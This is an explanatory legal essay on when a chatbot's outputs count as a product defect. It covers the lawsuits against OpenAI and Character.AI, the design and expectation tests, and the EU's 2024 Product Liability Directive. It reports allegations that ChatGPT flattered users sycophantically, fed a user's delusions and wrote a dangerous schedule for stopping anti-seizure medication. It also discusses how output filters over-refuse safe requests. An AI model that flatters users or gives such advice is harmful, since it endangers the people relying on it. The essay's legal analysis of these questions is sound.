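# When an AI model's behaviour counts as a defect

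## What a defect is, and how a language model is made

Product liability is the branch of law that makes a product's maker or seller pay for harm the product causes. Its central concept is the defect, a flaw for which the maker is answerable. Since 2024, people who believe that chatbots harmed them or their relatives have sued the companies behind the chatbots under this law. Lawyers, judges and developers have therefore had to work out which failures of a large language model, the program that generates a chatbot's text, are defects. All such models sometimes produce false, flattering or dangerous answers, and nobody knows how to build one that never does. The law has to tolerate some of these errors, because a rule that made every bad answer a defect would come close to a ban.

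In October 2026 a couple sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If that is true, the answer did terrible harm, but it may still be an error rather than a defect. Whether it is a defect depends largely on facts that a transcript of the conversation could not supply: how often the model responds to such requests in this way, what a person using ChatGPT could reasonably expect of it, and whether OpenAI could have built a version that handled the request better and was still useful to a nurse asking about the same drug.

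### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, whose history Sharkey (2024) traces in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint in one copy of a product. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is in the blueprint itself, so even perfectly built copies have it. An example is a car whose fuel tank is placed where an ordinary rear-end collision will rupture it. The third kind is a failure to warn of a risk that users would not see for themselves. Sharkey describes a manufacturer that sold a bare turbine, to which another firm then added gaskets containing asbestos. Workers who breathed the asbestos sued the turbine's maker for not warning them, and the US Supreme Court held that the maker could be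 responsible.

Lawyers usually argue that a chatbot's bad answer comes from a design defect, mostly because of how companies deliver these systems. Everyone who uses a given version of ChatGPT is talking to a copy of the same file of numbers, so there is rarely a single faulty copy to find, like one cracked bottle. A bad answer could still be called a manufacturing defect if it departed from the plan for the product, but that depends on what the plan is. If the plan is the developer's statement of how the model ought to behave, that tapering schedule departed from it, since OpenAI presumably never wanted its model to write it. But practically every bad answer departs from such a plan, so strict rules meant for cracked bottles would cover them all. If the plan is the trained model, the schedule conformed to it, and the complaint has to be that the plan was bad.

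Claimants have mostly taken the second route, while also pleading failure to warn. In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), users and bereaved families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's design is unreasonably dangerous and that the company released it without reasonable testing, guardrails or warnings.

### Strict liability and negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, so the evidence concerns what people at the company tested, knew and put off. Strict liability is liability for harm from a defective product, however careful the maker was. A customer injured by the exploding bottle would have to show a lapse on the assembly line to win in negligence, but under strict liability would only have to show that the bottle left the factory cracked and that the crack caused the injury.

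Sharkey recounts that judges had practical reasons for sparing the customer that search. The manufacturer is better placed to test its goods and track their failures, and it can spread the loss over all its customers through insurance or higher prices. An injured person can hardly prove what happened inside the factory. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products into its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a treatise that many courts follow although it isn't binding.

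These reasons carry less weight for designs, because engineers choose a design, whereas a manufacturing flaw is an accident on the production line. Someone therefore has to explain what would make the engineers' choice a bad one. There are two competing tests. Under the expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than its ordinary users reasonably expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Most American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for designs, according to Sharkey, who calls it "negligence-inflected". The word "strict" can therefore mislead, since a jury weighing a design's risks against its benefits does much of what it would do to judge whether the designers were careful. Strict liability still differs from negligence, because a company that tested its model diligently has a good answer to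 a negligence claim, but diligence alone does not make a design acceptable if its risks outweigh its benefits.

Claimants usually plead both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) surveys chatbot suits and lists both among the claims.

### The stages of making a model

A claim about a language model's design can't start from drawings, as one about a car can, because nobody wrote the line of code that produced the tapering schedule. It is therefore hard to say which part of the programming should have been different. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises the absence of such code as a possible obstacle to design claims. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on why a model picks certain words over others: "we have no idea,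 at a specific or precise level".

It is hard for a claimant to point to an alternative design for a single sentence the model produced. But people did choose the text the model learned from, the answers they rewarded and the checks they put around it, and a claimant has to look for an alternative design in those choices.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large body of text, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it minimises −log p(next token | preceding tokens), summed over the whole text. With natural logarithms, the penalty at a position is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of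 one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The formula treats a neurologist's tapering protocol the same way as a forum post by someone who quit their pills alone. The developer can favour the protocol by leaving out unvetted medical forums or by counting clinical references more heavily, but leaving out the forums may lose accurate accounts of side effects that appear nowhere else. Changing the pretraining data later is expensive because it means repeating the costliest single run in the process.

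After pretraining, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. They write or collect example conversations, choose which to include, and train the model on them with the same next-token method used in pretraining. OpenAI could have included many conversations in which a user wants to stop taking an anti-seizure drug and the assistant explains that withdrawal can cause seizures, asks whether the prescribing doctor knows, and gives no schedule for stopping.

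Reinforcement learning from human ratings is a further round of fine-tuning, and works differently. People see two answers to one request and pick the better. From many thousands of such picks the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The developer fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

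If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one, and if answer A leads by two points, about 88 per cent of raters should prefer it. The language model then writes answers, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it began. The resulting model depends heavily on who rated the answers and what instructions they were given. A lay rater might well prefer a tidy week-by-week schedule to an answer full of questions about doses and doctors. OpenAI could have had clinicians rate the medical answers, or told its raters to mark down dosing advice given without the relevant facts about the user. Developers now often have another model supply some of the ratings from written guidelines, and the choice to examine is then how those guidelines are worded. Ratings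 can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Claimants allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model was sycophantic.

The last two layers do not change the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The developer could add a sentence telling the model never to write a schedule for coming off prescription medicine. This alternative design would appeal to a claimant because it costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. It is a weaker fix than it appears, though, because models do not always follow such instructions, particularly late in long conversations.

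An output filter is a separate program that scores a draft answer for danger and blocks it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous schedules, but it also blocks more answers to pharmacists. The second effect is over-refusal, which means refusing or watering down help that would have been safe and useful.

Unlike a manufacturer whose bottles have left the factory, OpenAI can change ChatGPT after release. ChatGPT runs on servers under the company's control, so it can update the weights, the system prompt or the filters for everyone overnight. It also chooses what tests an update must pass first and how quickly to withdraw one that goes wrong. Because "ChatGPT" names a long series of designs, a claimant has to identify the one the user was talking to. The families in the California petition stressed to the court that their cases involved the same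 product "and even version". The developer's work also continues after launch. Sharkey points out that American law already puts duties on manufacturers after sale, including a duty to warn of substantial risks they learn about later, and argues that AI companies must do more than test a model before release and file the paperwork.

Different companies may handle different stages. A small firm may license a finished model and add only a system prompt and a filter. Sharkey compares the model's developer to a component maker, who can be liable under existing law for a defective component even though someone else assembled and sold the final product.

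In the California suits, "design" covers more than the model. The features that the petition attacks include human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy, which come largely from training. They also include ChatGPT's availability at any hour and its persistent memory of intimate details. This memory is ordinary software that stores facts about the user and feeds them back into later conversations. It is easier to challenge in one respect, because engineers specifically programmed it, so Amodei's point does not apply.

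### One answer and a tendency

Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the network assigns, so identical weights can give a careful answer to a request one time and a reckless answer the next. A tendency is the probability that the model will give a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of request. Tendencies are part of the design that every copy of the model shares, but a single output is only one random draw and is not part of that design.

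The tapering schedule, if ChatGPT wrote it, proves little more than that the probability of such an answer was above zero. Adding a second case doesn't help much, such as that of the Florida pastor who alleges, in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, that ChatGPT's bad medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. According to the petition, which uses OpenAI's own figures, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a hundred of them asked each week about changing a medicine, and the model gave a dangerous schedule to one in 100,000 of those who asked, it would give 70 dangerous schedules a week while handling 99.999 per cent of the requests safely. People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the model is defective.

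### Whether a model is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. A company that sells a service is generally liable only for negligence.

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product because it is not tangible. Sharkey quotes a California court that defined a product as a physical article that results from a manufacturing process, and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot's answer fits neither definition, because it is not a physical article and no human at OpenAI performs it. The exemption for services developed to protect doctors, architects, accountants and others who sell their judgment, and it is hard to see whose judgment it would protect here.

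Sharkey would drop the old distinction and allow a product claim when it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. Oddly, whether something counts as a product would then depend on how dangerous it is, so a harmless chatbot might not count even if it were built in the same way as a dangerous one. But her proposal follows the history she tells, in which judges widened liability first for the motor car and then for mass-produced goods because the scale of the danger had changed. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 instead simply lists software among products.

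American judges have more experience with social media, and they have disagreed about how to decide whether it is a product. In 2023 a California state court threw out a design claim against Meta on the ground that Facebook "is more akin to a service than a product". Later that year a federal court in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each challenged feature was like a product. National Law Review compares the two rulings. The feature-by-feature approach helps people suing AI companies, because they can challenge a memory function or a missing age check without having to establish whether the whole chatbot is a product.

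### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling on a chatbot reached a similar result. Character.AI is an app on which users talk to artificial characters, many of them invented by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the app's maker after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with the chatbot, killed himself. Her claims included strict liability for a defective design. The company asked the court to dismiss that claim, arguing that its chatbot was software and a service.

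On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, refused. Morrison Foerster reports that she noted that some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and others concerned design choices. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The company had also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's output as speech. Judge Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. According to Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that worked on Garcia's side, she also kept the company's two founders in the case and found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google had helped launch and sustain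 the service.

Under Judge Conway's distinction, a missing age check is easy to classify as design, but the tapering schedule is much harder to place. A complaint that OpenAI rewarded confident dosing advice in training is about design, yet the effects of that choice appear only in the model's words, which a defendant will call expression. The ruling gives later courts little help with this. It was also a ruling on the pleadings, for which a judge takes the allegations as true, so it let Garcia try to prove a defect but did not decide whether there was one.

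In January 2026, Garcia, Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury considered the app's design. By June, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) could list Character.AI's settlement alongside Florida's new suit against OpenAI.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

The question is now before a court in San Francisco, in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431). Coordination brings similar suits from different California counties before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for twelve suits on 3 February 2026. OpenAI had supported the request, and two of the claimants, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, had opposed it. His order also paused the cases, including any challenge to the pleadings, until a trial judge took over.

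The proceeding has grown quickly. On 14 October 2026, claimants filed four more suits, which their lawyers expected to join it (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported a total of 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman.

The proceeding appears to have produced no ruling by that date on whether ChatGPT is defective. The parties are still arguing over the threshold question of whether it is a product. OpenAI's lawyers describe ChatGPT in their filings as "a software-based service", while the families argue that OpenAI chose a design that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this made ChatGPT a defective product.

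A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, has got no further on the merits. The estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss the case or pause it in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the state cases might not resolve everything in the federal one, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew of, and what it knew about the risk of suicide may differ from what it knew about the risk of violence against others. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, but Bernard and Hendrix describe their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. A court could find for the states on that charge without deciding whether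 OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently.

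## Judging a model by what users reasonably expect

If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families will have to prove that its design is defective. California law gives them two ways to do so, one of which is the expectation test. For the tapering schedule, a jury would have to decide what an ordinary person expects when asking ChatGPT how to come off a medicine, and whether a schedule that could cause fatal seizures falls short of that.

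### The wording of section 402A

The test goes back to section 402A, the strict liability section of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under comment i, an explanatory note to that section, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an "ordinary consumer" would expect, meaning a buyer with the knowledge common to the community. For example, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous, because everyone knows that it makes people drunk and is especially bad for alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of fermentation, is unreasonably dangerous.

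The jury has to consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, whatever a particular user's naivety or expertise. An engineer who knows that ChatGPT picks its words partly at random might expect an occasional bad schedule, and a lonely teenager might believe everything it writes. The jury has to imagine someone between the two. It also has to consider only danger, so writing dull poems doesn't make a chatbot defective.

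Clune writes in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that almost every state adopted section 402A within a few years. The drafters probably had manufacturing defects in mind. The expectation test worked well for those because a jury could compare a cracked bottle with sound ones from the same line. When the design itself is flawed, every copy shares the flaw and the jury has no sound one for comparison. Many courts therefore began to weigh risks as well, and in 1998 the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)* dropped the expectation test as an independent standard for designs.

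Not all states followed. Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, counted fifteen states that used only the expectation test, eighteen that used only the risk-utility test and nine that let a claimant win under either. By their count, a jury in Kansas would judge ChatGPT by its users' expectations, while a jury in Texas would judge it by its risks and benefits.

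### How California narrowed the test

California's courts kept the test but have steadily narrowed it, as the state's Court of Appeal recounted in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant can prove a design defect in two ways. One is to show that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The other is a form of the risk-utility test, in which the maker has to justify the design. The words "reasonably foreseeable" matter for chatbots because a company can foresee that many users will rely on its chatbot for medical advice even if it tells them not to, so the advice still has to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

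In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a woman on a city bus fell and injured her hip when the bus turned sharply, because there was no bar or rail within reach of her seat. Although she called no expert witness, the California Supreme Court held that her testimony and photographs of the bus were enough to send the case to a jury, since jurors know from experience why a passenger needs something to hold.

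*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) was a much harder case for a layperson to judge. In a collision, the front wheel of a car tore loose, and the floor under the pedals crumpled and crushed the driver's ankles. The Supreme Court held that a jury could not know from ordinary experience how well a car should hold up in such a crash. It kept the expectation test for cases where users can recognise from everyday experience that a product fell below the minimum safety they take for granted. The court's examples were cars that explode while idling at a stoplight, lose their steering or brakes as they leave the dealership, or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles an hour.

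Lower courts have since disagreed about where everyday experience ends. Some let juries apply the test to airbags, but another refused to in a low-speed crash. Courts have applied it to the collapse of a driver's seat and to asbestos products that gave off toxic fibres in normal use, but not to a rare side effect of a drug or to a car's roof in a rollover. The airbag cases offer some encouragement to people suing AI companies. One of the courts reasoned that airbags had become commonplace, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users is surely commonplace too. The drug case is less encouraging. The court there refused to apply the test because consumers know little about how drugs work or how to assess their safety.

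### Harcourt v. Tesla

At trial, Mallory Harcourt gave up the risk-utility test and relied on the expectation test alone. In December 2018, four days after buying a Tesla Model X, she had parked in her driveway and left her key fob in the car with two doors open. Her son, aged two and a half, climbed in. The Model X had no start button, so with the fob inside, anyone could drive it by pressing the brake, shifting into gear and pressing the accelerator. The boy did this, and the car pinned his mother, who was eight and a half months pregnant, against a wall and fractured her leg and pelvis. She argued that ordinary consumers expect a two-year-old to be unable to start and drive a car.

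The trial judge ended the case after Harcourt presented her evidence, but remarked that Harcourt "may be right" that the car was defective. In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal affirmed. The judges accepted that Americans may well have the expectation Harcourt described. But an injury from a product is nearly always a surprise, and if surprise were enough, every product that hurt someone would have a design defect. Harcourt needed to show that ordinary consumers share an assumption about how a car should guard against misuse by toddlers. The judges could not find such an assumption for so unusual a misuse, in a car that also had safety features most cars lack, such as an optional PIN. Harcourt also had not identified a familiar safety feature that the car lacked. She mentioned the start button but never testified that she thought of it as a safety measure.

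The Court of Appeal ruled against Harcourt because the test she picked did not fit her accident and she had waived the other one. It did not find that the Model X was safe. The court certified the opinion for publication on 1 April, so the judge in the ChatGPT cases will have to consider it as precedent.

OpenAI could argue that the tapering schedule is an even clearer case for keeping the test from the jury. Ordinary users have little idea how well a language model should handle withdrawal from a particular drug, and "it should not have given her a dangerous schedule" is the kind of broad claim that failed in *Harcourt*. The parents could reply that asking a chatbot about a medicine is an ordinary thing to do, unlike what happened in Harcourt's driveway. A stronger reply would name a familiar protection that was missing. People are used to finding a warning about stopping suddenly in such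 a drug's leaflet. If the schedule had no such warning, jurors could notice that without an expert, just as the jurors in *Campbell* could notice that there was nothing to hold on to.

Harms that build up slowly fit the test less well. When a claimant alleges that a chatbot reinforced a delusion over months and thousands of messages, the cause may be an interaction between its training, its memory feature and the length of the conversation. Few people know from everyday experience how a chatbot should behave under those conditions, and a judge could easily compare the case to the crash in *Soule*.

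### The case for the test

Clune defends the test largely because of the evidence it requires. In a negligence case, the product's designers hold much of the proof. An injured person can more easily prove what consumers expect. Someone suing over a chatbot usually has the conversation and can collect the company's advertisements, while the ratings that shaped the model, the designs the company rejected and the results of its safety tests are on the company's servers.

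Roger Traynor, the California judge whose opinions did most to create strict liability, had the same concern about factories. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he described manufacturing processes as "frequently valuable secrets" that the public usually can't access or understand. The description fits the training of a language model at least as well. Even with full access to the files, a claimant might not learn why the model wrote a particular sentence, because the engineers often don't know either.

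In California, though, *Soule* removed part of this advantage. A claimant there must first persuade a judge that lay people can assess the failure. Harcourt had plenty of evidence about what happened in her driveway, but she did not get past this step.

The other main argument is about trust. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a power tool, Traynor wrote that putting a machine on the market implies "that it would safely do the jobs for which it was built". AI companies go further by training their models to write about epilepsy drugs as fluently and confidently as about pasta, and the California petition alleges that OpenAI also gave ChatGPT human-like mannerisms. If people come to rely on a chatbot as they would on a well-read friend, it seems fair to hold its maker to their expectations, because the maker has encouraged that reliance and earns money from it.

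The expectation test can also catch designs that would pass the risk-utility test. Gregory Keating, in a 2022 review for Jotwell, gives the example of *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, about a sport-utility vehicle whose high, narrow build suited it to off-road driving but made it unstable on slick pavement. The design passed the risk-utility test because some buyers reasonably wanted the off-road ability, but it failed the expectation test because people driving it on ordinary roads legitimately expected it to be steadier. A comparable case would be a chatbot that a company tuned to give pharmacists frank dosing figures and then offered, unchanged, to families. Its value to professionals might outweigh its risks, but a parent asking about a child's fever would have expected a more careful answer.

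### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that the test also keeps the law from penalising AI companies for adding safeguards.

His argument starts from manufacturing defects. The *Restatement (Third)* treats a departure from the blueprint as a departure from what the maker plainly intended, and it treats malfunctions the same way. This works for physical goods. An airbag's makers intend it to inflate in response to certain triggers. If it meets that specification and a passenger is injured anyway, it has done what its makers intended, so it has not malfunctioned.

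Geistfeld argues that AI developers, by contrast, state their safety goals as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so they intend the safe outcome itself. Any harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent then departs from their intent and is a malfunction. The developer is strictly liable for it, no matter how good the safeguard was or how unavoidable the failure.

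Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 requests a month that could lead to a dangerous tapering schedule. The first has no filter and supplies all 1,000 schedules. The second has a filter that stops 990. None of the first company's answers departs from a declared safety goal, so anyone they harm has to prove that the design was bad. The second company's ten misses do depart from such a goal, so it is liable for all ten without any inquiry into the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a company that tries to reduce harm has to pay whenever it falls short of perfection.

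He would remove the tax by going back to section 402A, which he reads, building on historical work by Michael Green, as a warranty from tort law instead of contract law. A contractual warranty traditionally protected only people who had dealt directly with the seller, and the seller could disclaim it. The tort version has neither limit. It protects consumers against malfunctions that frustrate their expectations, so the test for the second company's filter is whether it performed more dangerously than users would expect. Users adequately warned of the inherent dangers do not expect a filter to catch everything, so a miss is not automatically a malfunction and the tax no longer applies.

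The problem arises only if a court treats the stated goal as the design. A filter's threshold is also a specification, like an airbag's, and its engineers know from testing that some dangerous drafts will score below it. If the threshold is 0.8 and a dangerous draft scores 0.7, the filter works as designed when it lets the draft through. A court that treated the threshold as the design would find no departure from it and would not need Geistfeld's remedy. But a claimant's lawyer would quote the goal, and it isn't obvious why a court should prefer the threshold.

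The remedy also depends heavily on what counts as an "adequate" warning. If a line about possible mistakes under the text box is enough, companies could escape the tax and much other liability. If a warning has to convey how often a safeguard fails and on what subjects, companies would have to measure those failures and publish information they may prefer to keep private.

### The European standard

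Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The word "entitled" makes the test depend less on what people happen to believe. If the public came to assume that chatbots occasionally give lethal advice, an American jury that followed comment i strictly might have to find that such advice does not make a chatbot defective, just as good whiskey is not defective because it makes people drunk. A European court could still find the chatbot defective because people are entitled to expect safer advice.

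Courts have to take all the circumstances into account, and Article 7 lists nine kinds. They include how the maker presents the product, what uses are reasonably foreseeable, and the specific needs of its intended users, so a companion app aimed at teenagers has to be safe for teenagers. Courts must also consider any effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. They normally judge a product by what people could expect when it went on the market, but if the maker keeps control after that, they use the date it left the maker's control. Since OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT after release, a court might well judge an old model by what people could expect on the day it did harm.

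Another item on the list comes close to Geistfeld's worry. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This hardly applies to a chatbot as a whole, because a chatbot has many purposes, but it could apply to a moderation filter that one company sells to others. Courts would count each miss against the filter's seller, but only as one circumstance among several, not as automatic proof of a defect.

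Article 7 also provides that a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. Without this rule, each safer release of ChatGPT could be used as proof that the previous one was defective, and OpenAI would have a reason to hold improvements back. Because the rule is limited to the "sole reason", a claimant can still use the better model as part of a larger case, for example to argue that by 2027 people were entitled to expect a warning that every leading chatbot then gave.

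The Directive covers software that a company supplies commercially, even free of charge, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants can recover for medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as for physical injury. The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. If a chatbot's maker keeps replacing the model under the same name, the parties may well dispute which release counts as a new product.

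Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey made with less than four months left, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that its parliament passed an act on 8 October, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft closed on 12 November, and as of 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

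A directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law puts it into effect. Someone whom a chatbot harms in a state that is late in passing that law may therefore have to rely on the older rules for a while. The 1985 directive already defined a defect by the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so the delay matters mainly for whether that test applies to a chatbot at all. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old law.

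States may not make their rules stricter or laxer than the Directive except where it allows them to. A maker can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the Directive lets states deny makers this defence. This exception matters for language models because they often fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Reed Smith expects Finland to go on denying the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

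### Users without settled expectations

Masterman and Viscusi, law and economics scholars at Vanderbilt University, argue that courts cannot apply the ordinary expectation test predictably. Buyers of a complex product often had no definite belief about its risks, so a court can end up looking for an expectation that never existed. Consumers also differ from one another. Both problems seem worse for chatbots than for cars. A nurse, a programmer and a 14-year-old start with different assumptions, and developers replace models so often that an experienced user's assumptions may be based on a model that is no longer in service. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, quoted in Jotwell, objected to making liability depend on "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers".

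Clune replies that these critics are attacking an outdated version of the test. Courts that apply the test now ask more specific questions than they once did, and some weigh risks and benefits when deciding what a consumer would reasonably expect. Expert witnesses can explain a complicated design to jurors. She would keep the risk-utility test and make the expectation test available everywhere alongside it.

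Her reply deals better with the problem of vague expectations than with the problem of users' ignorance. An expert can tell jurors how often a model gives dangerous dosing advice, but that does not give ordinary users an expectation they never had. If the refinements mean that a claimant needs experts and a comparison of risks and benefits after all, the test also loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive to people without access to the company's files.

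In an earlier article, Geistfeld proposed that when consumers do not know how safe a design could be, courts applying the test should ask what a well-informed consumer would expect, and use a risk-utility analysis to find out. Keating, in the Jotwell review, doubts that this would guide courts very well. Well-informed people also differ in how much safety they want, so the disagreement that the test is meant to settle would remain. Some well-informed ChatGPT users, for example, would accept slightly less frank answers about drugs in return for a lower risk of a lethal answer, and others would not.

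Masterman and Viscusi propose asking only about the direction of a risk, not its size. Under their "specific consumer expectations test", a product is defective if consumers expected it, or a part of it, to reduce a particular risk and it increased that risk instead. An airbag that explodes when there has been no accident fails the test, while cigarettes that cause lung cancer pass, because consumers do not generally expect smoking to protect their lungs. If consumers have no such expectation about a product, courts would use the risk-utility test.

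This would work well for some parts of a chatbot. If a company adds a feature to protect users who mention suicide, and the feature encourages one of them, a jury wouldn't have to decide how good such a feature should be. The tapering schedule is a harder case. People taper a drug to avoid the dangers of stopping suddenly, so a schedule that caused seizures would have done the opposite of what the user wanted. But OpenAI could say that it built a general assistant and never meant it to reduce that risk.

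Masterman and Viscusi ran an experiment to check their proposal against people's actual preferences. Subjects chose among products with various risks of defects, then decided how to punish the makers of products that had turned out to have those defects. They demanded much heavier punishment when a product had done the opposite of its job, yet they had been willing to tolerate the risk of such a defect when choosing what to buy. Masterman and Viscusi take the results as support for their test. The results also suggest a difficulty for any version of it, because a jury considers the product only after someone has been hurt, when people are angriest, and may mistake that anger for an expectation that users had all along.

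Surveys of chatbot users could help if they described a situation, such as asking how to come off an epilepsy drug, and asked what respondents would assume about the answer. The share of people who call chatbots accurate measures a general attitude, whereas *Soule* concerns the minimum that ordinary users take for granted. The owner of an unreliable car expects it to break down but still assumes it won't explode, and people who believe that chatbots are often wrong can likewise assume that one would never give a patient a lethal schedule.

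### People who never used the product

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT allegedly fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother. The app could endanger her even if she had never opened it. But comment i refers to the consumer who buys the product, and it is hard to see what a bystander would expect of someone else's chatbot.

American courts let bystanders sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the goods. The test is also not hard to apply where users and bystanders want the same thing, since hardly anyone who opens a chatbot expects it to encourage a killing.

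The difficulty comes when users' interests conflict with other people's. A customer who wants a model that will answer anything, including questions about poisons, gets what he expects from one without safeguards, but anyone he might poison bears the risk. Asking what a well-informed consumer would expect does not help because, as the Jotwell review explains, Geistfeld's version of that test concerns the design that best serves a knowledgeable buyer and user, and leaves out other considerations that a full weighing of risks and benefits would include.

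The European wording avoids the problem by referring to "a person" rather than a user. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that the measure is the safety "that the public at large is entitled to expect". But the public includes both people who would benefit from a frank model and people it might endanger, and a court can hardly decide what they are all entitled to expect without weighing their interests against each other.

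### Warnings and advertising

A company can pass the expectation test by making its product safer or by getting users to expect less, and adding a sentence under the text box is much cheaper than retraining a model. How far that sentence lowers expectations depends on its content. In the experiment by Masterman and Viscusi, people adjusted their expectations when told directly that a product might not serve its purpose. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is far less specific. Someone who has read it may be ready for a wrong date in a history essay, but nothing in a confident week-by-week schedule for coming off a drug shows that it is one of the mistakes.

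Under European law, warnings or other information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, as Genorma notes. Article 15 of the Directive also requires states to ensure that a contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to an injured person. A warning can still affect a court's decision, because the court considers labelling and instructions among other circumstances.

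Advertising raises what users can reasonably expect of a model. If a company promotes its chatbot as a health companion, users may reasonably expect more of its answers about medicines. This is fair to the company, which chose the claim and hoped to profit from it. But it also means that two companies could offer identical models, and only the one that advertised its model this way would have a defective product. That is normal for a broken promise but strange for a design defect, which is supposed to be a flaw in the plan of the product.

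Obvious dangers create the opposite problem, because users who can see a danger expect it, whether or not there is a good reason for it. Geistfeld's earlier article, as the Jotwell review describes it, separates two kinds of obvious risk. Motorcycles are plainly more dangerous than cars, but some well-informed people accept the danger for what they get in return. In his view, people used to drive cars without airbags only because they had no safer choice. Such a design is defective even though everyone could see the risk. Most people now know that chatbots make things up and sometimes give bad advice, and they use them anyway. Whether they are more like motorcyclists or drivers without airbags depends on whether a developer could have built a safer chatbot, and on what users would have had to give up for it.

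## Judging a model by whether a safer design was feasible

California law lets the families in San Francisco use a form of the risk-utility test as well as the expectation test. A jury applying it to the tapering schedule would consider whether OpenAI could have built a safer version, how many dangerous schedules that version would have prevented, and what other users would have lost. The jury would not have to decide what the daughter could reasonably expect of ChatGPT.

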